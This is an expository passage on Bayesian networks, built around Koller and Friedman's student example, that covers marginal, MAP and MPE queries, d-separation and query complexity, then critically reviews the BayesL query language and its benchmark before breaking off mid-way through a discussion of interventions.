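# Formal queries and verification for Bayesian networks as a means of transparency

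## What a Bayesian network states and what it implies

A Bayesian network models several uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables, and a probability table for each node. The table gives the probability of each value of the node's variable for every combination of values of the node's parents (the nodes with an arrow into it). Together, the graph and tables define one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete description of the situation. Judea Pearl developed the formalism in the 1980s, and people have since built Bayesian networks for medicine, risk assessment, robotics and bioinformatics. Experts write some by hand, and algorithms learn others from data.

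Anyone can look up every assumption of the model in its graph or tables. But the answers an analyst wants usually depend on many tables, which few people can combine in their heads. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025) write in *BayesL* that the structure is transparent, but that analysts have had no unified way to express, query and verify what it implies. Formal queries and verification are meant to provide one. The analyst states a question or an expectation precisely, and an algorithm computes the answer or decides whether the expectation holds.

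### The student network

Koller and Friedman (2009), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, carry one small example through much of their textbook. A student takes a course. The grade depends on the student's intelligence and on the difficulty of the course. The student also sits the SAT, an American admissions exam, and the score depends only on intelligence. (The variable is called Test here, because SAT is also the name of a famous problem in logic.) Finally the professor, who never remembers her students, writes a recommendation letter after looking at the grade and nothing else. The chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* supplies these numbers:

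| Variable | Values of the parents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | none | easy 0.6, hard 0.4 |
| Intelligence | none | low 0.7, high 0.3 |
| Grade | low Intelligence, easy course | A 0.3, B 0.4, C 0.3 |
| Grade | low Intelligence, hard course | A 0.05, B 0.25, C 0.7 |
| Grade | high Intelligence, easy course | A 0.9, B 0.08, C 0.02 |
| Grade | high Intelligence, hard course | A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2 |
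| Test | low Intelligence | low 0.95, high 0.05 |
| Test | high Intelligence | low 0.2, high 0.8 |
| Letter | Grade A | weak 0.1, strong 0.9 |
| Letter | Grade B | weak 0.4, strong 0.6 |
| Letter | Grade C | weak 0.99, strong 0.01 |

To get the probability of a complete assignment, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

P(all five values) = P(Intelligence) × P(Difficulty) × P(Grade | Intelligence, Difficulty) × P(Test | Intelligence) × P(Letter | Grade)

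where the upright bar means "given". For a student of high intelligence who gets a B in an easy course, scores high on the Test and receives a weak letter, the product is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.004608, or about one student in 217.

The formula is shorter than probability theory alone would allow. Any joint distribution over five variables can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities, but the last factor would then condition Test on all four other variables and need a separate number for each of their 24 combinations. The graph allows a shorter formula because a missing arrow is an assumption that, once the parents of a variable are known, its other non-descendants give no further information about it. In the student network, this reduces the number of free parameters from 47 to 15. The arrows here follow causal intuition, as they often do in practice, but the definition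 does not require this. Causal direction starts to matter when someone intervenes by setting a variable from outside, which differs from observing it.

### Queries

The answer to a marginal query is the probability of a value before any evidence comes in, such as P(Letter = strong). Averaged over easy and hard courses, a student of low intelligence gets A, B or C with probabilities 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46, so the probability of a strong letter is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.6 + 0.46 × 0.01 = 0.3886. The same calculation for high intelligence gives 0.7677. Weighting the two results by the probabilities of low and high intelligence, 0.7 and 0.3, gives about 0.502. This probability is not listed in any of the network's five tables but is computed from four of them.

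A conditional query asks for a probability given evidence. Suppose a recruiter learns that the student got a C. The probability of high intelligence falls from 0.3 to 0.079, and the probability that the course was hard rises from 0.4 to 0.629. If the recruiter then learns that the student's Test score was high, the probability of high intelligence rises to 0.578, because students of low intelligence rarely score high. The probability of a hard course also rises, to about 0.76. No arrow connects Test and Difficulty, and the score affects the probability of a hard course only because a C is harder to explain by low intelligence once the student has scored high.

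Two further kinds of query return values of variables rather than a number. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) query returns the most probable joint assignment to a chosen set of variables, given the evidence and summing over all other variables. An MPE (most probable explanation) query returns the most probable joint assignment to all the variables that are not evidence. The student network shows how much their answers can differ.

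Suppose that the letter is strong, and ask for the most probable pair of values for Intelligence and Test:

| Intelligence | Test | Probability given a strong Letter |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.514 |
| high | high | 0.367 |
| high | low | 0.092 |
| low | high | 0.027 |

The answer is low and low, which may well surprise a reader who has just seen that bright students get strong letters twice as often as the others. A strong letter does raise the probability of high intelligence, but because that probability starts at only 0.3, it rises to 0.458, still below one half.

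The MPE query on the same evidence returns high intelligence, a high Test score, an easy course and an A, with probability 0.232. The most probable complete assignment therefore has high intelligence, while the most probable pair of values for intelligence and Test score is low and low. Both answers are correct, because the probability of the low-low pair is a sum over several complete assignments: an A in an easy course (0.214), a B in an easy course (0.191), a B in a hard course (0.079) and a few less probable ones. Each of these is less probable than the MPE assignment, but their sum is greater than the corresponding sum for the high-high pair.

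Nicoletti and colleagues ran both queries in their own tool and got the same two results for intelligence, low for the pair and high for the complete explanation.

*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) describes engineers who want the most probable combination of healthy and broken components in a faulty system. Because MPE is easier to compute, people often run it and keep only the health variables from the answer. The result is usually not the most probable combination of health states, and choosing the most likely state of each component separately does not reliably find that combination either.

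### Reading independence off the graph

Some questions need no numbers at all. Whether one variable can carry information about another, given certain evidence, depends on the trails between them, where a trail is any sequence of edges regardless of the direction of the arrows. Three patterns decide whether information can pass through a variable in the middle of a trail:

- In a chain, such as Intelligence → Grade → Letter, information passes until the middle variable becomes evidence. A recruiter who knows about the C puts high intelligence at 0.079, and a weak letter on top of it leaves the figure at 0.079.
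- In a fork, such as Grade ← Intelligence → Test, the same rule applies. Grade and Test tell us about each other only while Intelligence is unknown.
- In a collider, such as Intelligence → Grade ← Difficulty, the rule flips. Nothing passes until there is evidence on the middle variable or on one of its descendants.

A longer trail is open only if every variable along it lets information through. If no trail between two variables is open, the evidence d-separates them. For example, the trail Difficulty → Grade ← Intelligence → Test connects Difficulty and Test. With no evidence, the collider at Grade closes this trail, so a high Test score leaves the probability of a hard course at 0.4. Observing a weak letter opens the trail, because Letter is a descendant of Grade. The letter alone raises the probability of a hard course to 0.538, and a high Test score then raises it to 0.603. Observing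 Intelligence closes the trail again.

An algorithm can check d-separation in time linear in the size of the graph, without listing the trails, of which there may be exponentially many. It first marks every node that is evidence or has evidence among its descendants. It then searches outward from one variable and stops wherever the trail is blocked.

D-separation is sound, meaning that if the evidence d-separates two variables, they are independent given that evidence in every distribution that factorises along the graph. This independence holds whatever the numbers in the probability tables. Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2025) call it structural independence in *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, and distinguish it from stochastic independence, which depends on the numbers.

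Two variables can be independent without being d-separated. Suppose A → B, and B takes its second value with probability 0.6 whichever of its two values A takes. No evidence can d-separate A and B, because an arrow connects them, but they are independent because the two rows of B's table are equal. A failure of d-separation guarantees only that some choice of tables makes the variables dependent.

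Meek (2013), *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, proves the stronger result that almost every choice of tables produces only the independencies that the graph entails. In the two-node network, let p be the probability of A's second value, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for the two entries of 0.6. The variables are independent exactly when p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) = 0. If p is neither 0 nor 1, this requires q₁ = q₀, which is the diagonal of the square of possible values for q₀ and q₁ and has no area. Meek's proof generalises this argument. Every independence that the graph does not entail requires the table entries to solve a polynomial equation that is not trivially true, and the solutions of such an equation have zero volume. A finite network has only finitely many such independencies, so the tables that produce any of them also have zero volume in total.

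How reassuring this is depends on where the numbers come from. The theorem concerns tables drawn at random from a smooth distribution, and nobody fills in tables that way. An expert may enter two equal rows on purpose, or write a rule as zeros and ones. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) lists deterministic relations and paths whose effects cancel among the sources of extra independence. Meek remarks that, for learning from data, the interesting problem is near violations. If the rows had read 0.60 and 0.61, A and B would be dependent, but too weakly for most people to care. D-separation therefore guarantees independence, but without it, dependence is only possible, and its size has to be calculated from the tables.

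### From a query to a specification

The query P(Letter = strong | Grade = A) returns 0.9. With the threshold "at least 0.8" added, it returns true. The query with its threshold is a specification, meaning a property that the network is required to have. It covers only one case, and specifications are more useful when they cover many.

Suppose an analyst expects that, given a strong letter, high intelligence is more likely than low, whatever the Test result. The probability of high intelligence is 0.931 with a high Test score but 0.151 with a low one, so the specification fails, and Test = low is the counterexample. A counterexample is often more useful than "false" alone because it shows where to look. Here, the table for Test may make a low score too strong a sign of low intelligence, or the expectation may have been wrong.

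A weaker specification does hold: a strong letter never makes high intelligence less likely, whatever else the analyst knows about Difficulty and Test. Each of those two variables can be unknown or have one of two values, which makes nine cases. In easy courses, highly intelligent students get strong letters with probability 0.858, compared with 0.513 for other students. In hard courses, the probabilities are 0.632 and 0.202. Test doesn't affect the comparison because it is independent of Letter given Intelligence. A person can check these nine cases on paper, but with twenty such variables there would be about 3.5 billion.

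A model checker is a program that decides whether a formula holds in a model. The model checker for BayesL, a query language for Bayesian networks, returns true or false for thresholds and independence statements, a number for a probability, and an assignment for MAP and MPE. All these answers are derived from the network's graph and tables. "True" means that the graph and tables entail the property, but if the tables are wrong about real students, the property may be wrong about them too.

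### Why the answers can be expensive

A Bayesian network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Each variable becomes an independent node that is true with probability 1/2, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose probabilities come from its truth table. The last node represents the whole formula, so the probability that it is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. For "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃", this probability is 1/8, because one of the eight assignments satisfies the formula. Computing the probability therefore amounts to counting satisfying assignments, and no fast method of doing this is known for large formulas.

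Park and Darwiche use such constructions to rank the queries. Each has a yes-or-no version, which asks whether some probability exceeds a given bound, and each version belongs to a different complexity class:

| Question | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete assignment (MPE) above the bound? | NP-complete | Search among exponentially many candidates, each easy to check |
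| Is the probability of the evidence above the bound? | PP-complete | Add up exponentially many cases and see whether they make a majority |
| Is there an assignment to the chosen variables (MAP) above the bound? | NP^PP-complete | Search among exponentially many candidates, where checking a single one is already a PP problem |

A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Computing the probability itself, rather than only comparing it with a bound, is #P-complete, where #P is the counting counterpart of PP. Sampling does not solve PP problems efficiently in general. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) points out that the majority in a PP problem may be exponentially small, so detecting it would take an enormous sample. The same paper places monotonicity, the property that raising an input never lowers the output, in co-NP^PP, the complement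 of MAP's class. The algorithm must establish that no counterexample exists, and testing each candidate takes a probability computation.

These are statements about the worst case. Many real networks are manageable thanks to variable elimination, which removes variables one at a time by multiplying the tables that mention a variable and summing it out. The time and memory this takes depend mainly on the size of the largest intermediate table. Treewidth measures how small that table can be kept with the best elimination order. Probability and MPE queries take time exponential in treewidth but only linear in the number of variables. MAP benefits less because it has to sum over the unwanted variables before it maximises over the chosen ones, which rules out many good orders. Park and Darwiche show that MAP remains NP-complete even on polytrees, networks with at most one trail between any two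 nodes, and that no efficient algorithm can approximate it there with a useful guarantee. The student network is a polytree, and MAP is easy on it because it has only 48 complete assignments, but MAP could still be intractable on a large polytree.

### Three senses of transparency

Koller and Friedman call the representation transparent because a human expert can understand and evaluate its semantics and properties. This explanation treats three separable things as one.

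People can read the parts of a Bayesian network. A pathologist, for example, can look at one row of a probability table and disagree with it. Pathfinder, an early system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, shows the limits of this kind of inspection. Its expert had assigned probability zero to some findings that were merely unlikely, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. These zeros were visible in the tables, yet the textbook says in one passage that they caused 10 percent of the misdiagnoses and in another that they caused misdiagnoses in 10 percent of all cases. A later version had around 75,000 parameters, and it is hard to imagine anyone reading them all.

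Formal queries and verification can compute the consequences of a network, at least when its treewidth and the query make this feasible. A specification that forbids zero probabilities except where they are true by definition would have caught Pathfinder's error without anyone having to foresee which patient it would harm.

Whether a person understands the network is a separate question that can only be answered with evidence from people. The low-low answer took little arithmetic and is correct to three decimals, but someone who expected a bright student still has to work out why. Before the letter is considered, seven in ten students are not bright, and the letter is not strong enough evidence to raise the probability of a bright student above one half. The tables contain the numbers needed for this explanation and the checker confirms the result, but neither provides the explanation.

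## A query language for whole networks: BayesL

Most software for Bayesian networks answers one kind of question at a time. An analyst calls one function for a probability, another for the most probable assignment and perhaps a third for d-separation, then compares the outputs by eye. Nicoletti and colleagues argue that tools such as GeNIe and Bayes Server let people build a network and compute with it, but give them no formal way to specify how it should behave and have a program check that it does. They propose BayesL (pronounced "Basil") for this purpose. One BayesL formula can combine a probability, a threshold, a hypothetical change to a table and a statement about independence.

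Nicoletti and colleagues posted a first version in June 2025. The enlarged 2026 version includes a model-checking algorithm, a prototype tool and a benchmark. The group had already written similar logics for fault trees and attack trees, which engineers use to analyse failures and security breaches. In all these logics, the analyst writes formulas about the model's own variables. *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (Salmani and Katoen, 2020) instead translates the network into a Markov chain, so the analyst has to state properties of the chain.

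### Atoms and three layers

The smallest BayesL formula is an atom, which compares a variable with a value, as in Grade = A. If the values have an order, here C < B < A, the atom Grade > C is true for both an A and a B. An atom can also compare two variables whose values share the same order. The analyst can join atoms with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Whether such a combination is true depends only on a complete assignment of values to the variables, not yet on probabilities.

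Layer 1 adds inference. The expression P(α | β) stands for the probability of one combination of atoms given another. To evaluate it, one adds up the joint probabilities of all complete assignments that satisfy both α and β, and divides by the total for those that satisfy β. If no assignment with positive probability satisfies β, the expression has no value. One of the example queries on the student network is

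P(Letter = strong | Test = high ∨ Grade = A)

With the textbook tables, 45 percent of students have a high Test score or an A, and 79 percent of those get a strong letter. Another query, P(Grade < A ∨ Difficulty = easy), returns 0.926 because the condition excludes only the 7.4 percent of students who get an A in a hard course.

Layer 1 also contains MAP, written MAP(Intelligence, Test | Letter = strong), and MPE, which BayesL defines as MAP over all variables that do not occur in the evidence. This matches the usual definition when the evidence fixes the value of every variable that occurs in it. But evidence such as Grade < A leaves open whether Grade is B or C. MPE then omits Grade from what should be a complete explanation, and the algorithm sums over B and C instead of choosing between them.

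The last part of Layer 1 is the table edit. An analyst might wonder what would happen if bright students did better in hard courses. In BayesL, this becomes a suffix to the formula:

[Grade = A | Intelligence = high, Difficulty = hard ↦ 0.9]

The edit sets one entry of Grade's table to 0.9. To keep the row's sum at 1, BayesL multiplies each of the other entries in the row by (1 − new value) / (1 − old value), which preserves the ratios between them. Here the factor is 0.1 / 0.5, so the row for A, B and C changes from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 to 0.9, 0.06, 0.04.

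This rule has two awkward consequences. First, if the old entry is 1, the factor divides by zero and the edit is undefined, so an analyst cannot use it to lower a probability that someone entered as a certainty. Editing one of the zeros in the same row does work. Second, two edits to the same row interfere with each other. Suppose the analyst wants the row to read 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and sets A to 0.6, then B to 0.3. The first edit gives 0.6, 0.24, 0.16. The second rescales A along with C, giving 0.553, 0.3, 0.147. To get the intended row, the analyst would have to set A to about 0.706 first. Nicoletti and colleagues warn that the order of edits matters, and give the example of two edits to the same entry, where the innermost one takes effect.

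Layer 2 compares a probability with a fixed number and returns true or false. Its formulas can again use "and", "or", "not" and table edits. The failed specification from the student network, that a strong letter makes high intelligence more likely than low whatever the Test result, looks like this in Layer 2:

P(Intelligence = high | Letter = strong ∧ Test = high) > 0.5 ∧ P(Intelligence = high | Letter = strong ∧ Test = low) > 0.5

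The second probability is only 0.151, so the formula is false. BayesL has no phrase for "whatever the Test result", so the analyst has to write out both cases, which would be impractical with twenty unobserved variables. The checker returns only "false", not which half failed, so the analyst has to run the halves separately to find the counterexample.

The right side of the comparison has to be a constant, so a formula can't directly state that a strong letter never makes high intelligence less likely, because that compares two probabilities. The analyst can instead compute P(Intelligence = high) = 0.3 first and then test whether P(Intelligence = high | Letter = strong) is at least 0.3. But if someone later changes the table for Intelligence, the 0.3 in the formula will be out of date without warning. Nicoletti and colleagues plan to allow differences between probabilities in a future version.

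Layer 3 concerns the graph. The formula IDP(X, Y | E) is true when the variables in E d-separate X from Y, so the numbers in the tables do not affect it. IDP(Intelligence, Letter | Grade) is true, because Grade blocks the only trail. IDP(Difficulty, Test | Letter) is false, because Letter is a descendant of the collider at Grade. Layer 3 formulas can also include Layer 2 formulas, as in

P(Letter = strong | Grade = A) ≥ 0.8 ∧ IDP(Intelligence, Letter | Grade)

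Both halves are true, and both might be useful to a recruiter. An A nearly always earns a strong letter, and once the grade is known, the letter adds no information about intelligence.

### From a formula to standard inference

The algorithm takes a formula and a network, splits the formula into its parts and calls itself on each part. What it does next depends on the outermost operator:

- For "and", it checks both sides on the same network.
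- For a threshold, it computes the probability and compares the result with the number.
- For a table edit, it makes a changed copy of the network and evaluates the formula inside the edit on that copy. The rest of the formula still refers to the original.
- For IDP, it calls an existing d-separation routine.
- For a probability or a MAP query, it turns the conditions into new nodes and then calls a standard inference method.

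The last step lets BayesL handle complicated conditions with existing inference methods. Most exact methods take evidence of the form "this variable has this value", which "Test = high or Grade = A" does not fit. The algorithm therefore adds a true-or-false node for each atom. The node for Grade = A has Grade as its only parent and is true with probability 1 if the grade is an A and 0 otherwise. Another node combines the two atoms according to the truth table for "or". The condition can then be entered as ordinary evidence that this last node is true. The new nodes have no arrows back into the network, so they do not change the distribution over the original variables.

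The same construction shows why probability queries are hard in general. A long formula can connect variables that were far apart in the graph, which can increase the treewidth and therefore the computation required.

It also exposes a limit of Layer 3. Among students who have a high Test score or an A, the probability of a hard course is 0.4 for those with a high score, the same as for all students. For those with a low score it is only 0.143, because they must have an A, and As are rarer in hard courses. Test and Difficulty are therefore dependent within this group, although IDP(Difficulty, Test) is true for students as a whole. The new node for the condition is a collider, and conditioning on it opens a trail between them. The third argument of IDP takes only variables, not conditions with "or", so an analyst cannot ask the checker whether the two are independent within this group. Anyone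 who selects cases by such a rule and then relies on an independence that holds for the full population could be misled.

### A compound formula, step by step

Nicoletti and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a formula that uses all three layers. In the names used here, its first part is

P(Letter = strong | Grade > C ∧ Test = high) ≥ 0.7

with the edit that raises the probability of an A for bright students in hard courses to 0.9. The second part is IDP(Intelligence, Letter | Grade), and the whole formula requires both.

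The algorithm processes the "and" first, starting with its left side. To apply the edit there, it copies the network and changes the row to 0.9, 0.06, 0.04. It then evaluates the threshold on this copy, which requires computing the probability inside it. For this, it adds nodes for Letter = strong, Grade > C, Test = high and the "and" that joins the last two, and calls the inference routine. The printed result is about 0.81, which exceeds 0.7, so the left side is true. For the right side, the algorithm returns to the original network, finds that Grade d-separates Intelligence from Letter, and reports that the whole formula is true.

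The final verdict is correct, but 0.81 does not follow from the textbook tables. After the edit, 22.3 percent of all students have a high Test score and an A, and 2.9 percent have a high score and a B. Strong letters go to 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, so the weighted average is 0.865. A result of 0.81 would require 70 percent of these students to have an A, but the tables give 88 percent.

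A different set of tables could explain a discrepancy like this, and there are signs of one elsewhere in the results. Four of the printed answers for the student network can be compared with the textbook tables:

| Query | From the textbook tables | Printed result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong letter, given high intelligence, a hard course and a high Test score | 0.632 | 0.5730 |
| Hard course, given a weak letter | 0.538 | 0.5442 |
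| Strong letter, given a high Test score or an A | 0.790 | 0.7777 |
| Grade below A, or an easy course | 0.926 | 0.9260 |

Swapping the probabilities of a B and a C for bright students in hard courses, so that the row reads 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, reproduces all four printed results exactly. The last result is the same either way because it depends only on the probability of an A. But the paper's text gives 0.3 as the probability of a B in this row, as does *The Bayesian Network Representation*, and the edited row in the worked example also follows from the textbook numbers. The network file used for the benchmark probably has the two entries swapped. The swapped row would give about 0.867 for the compound query, though, so the 0.81 must have some other cause.

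None of these slips changes a result from true to false, but they show that a model checker can compute correctly from the wrong tables. No formula in the benchmark tests whether the tables are the ones the analyst intended. A formula such as P(Grade = B | Intelligence = high ∧ Difficulty = hard) = 0.3 would have caught the swap.

### Seven networks and 63 queries

Nicoletti and colleagues tested their tool on seven networks from a public repository:

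| Network | Subject | Variables | Queries | Slowest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grades | The student example | 5 | 9 | under 1 s |
| insurance | Car insurance risks | 27 | 25 | 4 s |
| win95 | Printing problems in Windows 95 | 76 | 11 | 6 s |
| andes | Physics tutoring | 223 | 3 | 23 s |
| pigs | Genetics of pig breeding | 441 | 8 | 70 s |
| link | Genetic linkage | 724 | 3 | 85 s |
| munin | Diagnosis of neuromuscular disease | 1,041 | 4 | 152 s |

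The tool is a command-line prototype, and it ran on a machine with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. It offers exact inference by variable elimination and approximate inference by rejection sampling. The sampler draws random assignments of values to all the variables, discards those that do not match the evidence and counts how often the condition of interest holds among the rest. Each run drew ten million samples.

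Variable elimination answered 53 of the 63 queries in less than a second. Seven took between 2 and 152 seconds, and three ran out of memory. Network size alone explains little of this, since the query for the probability of a severe finding in MUNIN, the largest network, also took less than a second. Nearly all the queries that were slow or ran out of memory were MAP or MPE queries. Computing the most probable pathology and type of neuropathy in MUNIN, given a severe finding, took 152 seconds, although the answer covers only two variables. The MPE query with the same evidence ran out of memory after 483 seconds. The MAP and MPE queries on Link also ran out of memory.

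Nicoletti and colleagues consider the difficulty of queries that assign many variables hard to avoid in principle. The complexity results for MAP support this view. The case is weaker for MPE, because variable elimination can answer an MPE query with roughly the same time and memory as a probability query that involves the whole network. The fast probability queries on MUNIN don't indicate how much time and memory that would take, since they involve only the queried variables and their ancestors, whereas an MPE query involves all 1,041 variables. The memory failures could therefore come from a high treewidth or from the prototype, and the benchmark does not show which.

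Sampling has limits too, because only the samples that match the evidence can be used. A severe finding in MUNIN has probability 0.01, so about 100,000 of the ten million samples match it. That is plenty for estimating a probability, but may be too few for an MPE query. Each sample assigns values to more than a thousand variables, and few samples are likely to agree on all of them, so the most frequent assignment may be little better than one picked at random. On Link, the evidence has probability 0.0002, which leaves about 2,000 samples. The published results give the sampler's running times but only variable elimination's answers, so readers cannot compare the two methods' accuracy.

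### How much of the gap other tools already fill

The benchmark networks come from the repository of bnlearn, a package for the statistics language R that has its own query function. Nicoletti and colleagues say that this function roughly covers Layer 1 of BayesL without table edits. That is fair, although bnlearn also accepts conditions on continuous variables, while BayesL handles only variables with finitely many values. bnlearn's *Approximate Monte Carlo inference* gives examples with "and" and "or" in both the event and the evidence, and comparisons such as F ≥ A² for continuous variables.

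The two tools differ most in how they handle thresholds. The bnlearn function estimates probabilities by sampling, and bnlearn's *Perform conditional probability queries* warns that the answer may vary slightly from run to run. In one of the package's examples, the same query returns 0.230 the first time and 0.246 the second. With ten million samples it returns 0.241. If a specification required at least 0.24, the same network would fail on the first run and pass on the second. Exact inference removes this problem, but according to bnlearn's documentation, its exact method accepts only fixed values and some limited forms of uncertain evidence. BayesL's extra nodes turn a condition with "or" into a fixed value, so the analyst can get an exact answer even when the condition is complicated. BayesL's own sampler has the same problem as bnlearn's near a threshold, though ten million samples reduce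 it.

Two similar-looking queries in bnlearn can also differ in meaning, depending on the sampling method. Given evidence that D is "b" or "c", the default method keeps the samples in which D has either value. The alternative, likelihood weighting, takes a list containing "b" and "c" and treats the two values as equally likely. The answers may be quite different if the network makes "b" much more common than "c". A language with published semantics, such as BayesL, at least lets the analyst check which of the two questions a formula stands for.

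*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) had presented a framework for verifying Bayesian networks against formal requirements a year before BayesL, with safety-critical uses in mind. It relies on SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment satisfying a logical formula. Nicoletti and colleagues do not cite it. Their claim that no unified way existed to express, query and verify is therefore best read as a claim about the combination of features, and in that form it still looks defensible. Unlike BayesL, some logical languages for querying decision trees and other classifiers let a formula range over all inputs at once, for example to state that a classifier gives the same answer however someone fills in the missing values.

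### Edits that cannot change the answer

The transparency that Nicoletti and colleagues promise rests on the analyst writing a formula that matches the question. The first example query in their paper shows how this can go wrong. In words, the question is whether the probability of a strong letter improves beyond 0.7 once bright students have a 0.9 chance of an A in hard courses. The formula is

P(Letter = strong | Grade = A) ≥ 0.7 [Grade = A | Intelligence = high, Difficulty = hard ↦ 0.9]

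The checker returns true, but the edit doesn't affect this result. The professor looks only at the grade, and a student with an A gets a strong letter with probability 0.9. Because the formula concerns only students who already have an A, changing how many students get one leaves that probability at 0.9, whether the analyst sets the entry to 0.1 or 0.99.

If the formula leaves out the condition Grade = A, the edit does raise the probability of a strong letter, from 0.502 to 0.528. The University of Liverpool's *PGM Reasoning Patterns* also gives 0.502 for these tables before the edit. The increase is small because only 12 percent of students are both bright and in a hard course. For those students, the probability rises from 0.632 to 0.846. Without the condition, "at least 0.7" is false, so the checker would return no for the question as worded.

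A program could catch such a mistake with little computation. It would treat the uncertain entry as an extra parent of the node whose table the edit changes. If the evidence d-separates this extra parent from the variable in the query, no edit to the table can change the answer, as long as the evidence keeps a positive probability. In the example, the only trail from the extra parent to Letter runs through Grade, which is evidence, so the edit has no effect. BayesL already calls a d-separation routine for Layer 3, and could run this check on every edit and warn the analyst.

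The compound formula passes the check. Its evidence is that the grade is better than a C, so the grade could be an A or a B, and the edit changes how likely each is. This raises the probability of a strong letter from 0.834 to 0.865. Both values exceed 0.7, so the formula is true with or without the edit. A strong letter has probability at least 0.6 for every student with an A or a B, and the group meets the 0.7 threshold as long as at least a third of its students have an A.

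Checking a threshold after an edit therefore shows little about what the edit did. The printer case study has the same weakness. Its query checks whether an application is working correctly with probability at least 0.995, given a network printer that produces no output and an edit that makes a corrupt data file 90 percent likely. The answer is true, but the results do not include the answer without the edit. An analyst has to run the query with and without the edit and compare the probabilities to learn its effect. The benchmark names this property "prob_intervention", but whether editing a table amounts to intervening in the world is a separate question.

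### What "influences" means

BayesL has a second operator for the graph, INFL(X, Y | E), which Nicoletti and colleagues read as "X influences Y, given E". They define it as the negation of IDP, so it is true whenever d-separation fails, meaning that some trail between X and Y is open. An open trail allows X and Y to be dependent, but whether they are depends on the values in the probability tables.

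One table edit is enough to separate the two. In the student network, bright students get a high Test score with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.05. Change the 0.05 to 0.8:

[Test = high | Intelligence = low ↦ 0.8]

The two rows of the table for Test are now identical, so the score gives no information about intelligence. P(Intelligence = high | Test = high) is 0.3, the same as P(Intelligence = high). But the arrow from Intelligence to Test is still in the graph, so INFL(Intelligence, Test) is still true.

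INFL also has no direction, although the word "influences" suggests one. An open trail from Intelligence to Letter is also open from Letter to Intelligence, so INFL(Letter, Intelligence) is true whenever INFL(Intelligence, Letter) is, though few people would say that a professor's letter influences a student's intelligence. The operator doesn't measure strength either. INFL(Test, Difficulty | Letter) is true, but given a weak letter, a high Test score raises the probability of a hard course only from 0.538 to 0.603.

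In the benchmark's written answers, an open trail is taken to show dependence, without any check of the probabilities. For the printer network, the checker finds that the setting for network printing does not d-separate the printing problem from the state of the network, and the written answer is that the two "are dependent". The insurance network's answer contains the same inference about accidents and theft, given where the driver lives. Both statements may well be true, but the d-separation test cannot establish them, whereas two probability queries could. For example, if drivers whose cars were stolen had a different probability of a severe accident from drivers with the same home base whose cars were not, that would prove dependence and show its size. Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge that BayesL covers only independence in the graph. Aghamov and colleagues also deal with independence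 that depends on the probabilities, in networks that change over time.

### The answers in words

For each of the 63 queries, the appendix gives the formula, the question and answer in English, and the computed result. This format suits readers who do not want to parse formulas. It also lets them check the English answers against the computed results, and many of the answers do not match.

Twenty-five of the English answers are numbers, and 18 of these differ from the computed result by more than rounding. For the probability of a severe finding in MUNIN, the English answer is 0.1 and the computed result is 0.0100. For one genetic variant in Link, the figures are 0.01 and 0.0002. For the probability that a moderate accident causes severe damage in the insurance network, they are 0.5 and 0.1905. The English answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a single error of scale cannot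 be the cause. Many are round figures such as 0.25 and 0.5, and may be guesses or placeholders that nobody replaced after the tool had run.

Sometimes the error changes the conclusion as well as the number. One insurance query is for the probability of a severe accident with severe damage to the car. Another is for the probability of either that or a theft with property costs in the highest category. The written answers are 0.02 and 0.2, so a reader would conclude that theft accounts for most of the risk. The computed result is 0.1069 for both queries, which means that theft with such costs adds practically nothing to the probability.

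The most instructive mismatch is in the student network example. The query is for the most probable combination of grade, difficulty and Test score, given a strong letter. The written explanation gives the intuitive answer of an A, an easy course and a high Test score. The tool returned the same grade and difficulty but a low Test score. The tool is correct, since with the textbook tables the combination with a low score has probability 0.273 and the one with a high score has 0.243. The written answer instead matches the MPE assignment, which also includes high intelligence. The query sums over intelligence, and the many less gifted students who got an A in an easy course make a low score more probable. The paper is about making networks easier to understand, but a reader who relied only on its English explanation of this five-variable example would get the wrong Test score. Nicoletti and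 colleagues did not test how well readers understand the formulas or the answers.

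## Table edits, interventions and counterfactuals

Nicoletti and colleagues describe BayesL's table edits as a way to explore "counterfactual what-if scenarios", and they label one edit in their benchmark an intervention. Research on causation distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents the usual three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. A table edit has no fixed place in this hierarchy, because it changes the model without specifying what the change represents.

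Here are four questions about the student network:

- Conditioning: a student got an A. How likely is it that she is highly intelligent?
- Table edit: what would the network imply if bright students in hard courses got an A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5?
- Intervention: the university gives every student an A, whatever their work is like. What follows?
- Counterfactual: one particular bright student took a hard course and got a C. Would she have got an A in an easy course?

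The network's graph and tables are enough to answer the first three:

| | High intelligence | Hard course | High Test score | Strong letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence and no change | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.502 |
| Conditioning on an A | 0.613 | 0.204 | 0.510 | 0.900 |
| Editing the one entry to 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.528 |
| Giving everyone an A | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.900 |

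Of all students, 36.2 percent get an A, and 22.2 percent are bright and get an A. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.613. But if the university hands out As to everyone, an A is no longer a sign of anything, and the probability of high intelligence stays at 0.3. Pearl's notation for this is do(Grade = A). To compute it, one drops Grade's own table from the product that defines the joint distribution and fixes the grade everywhere else:

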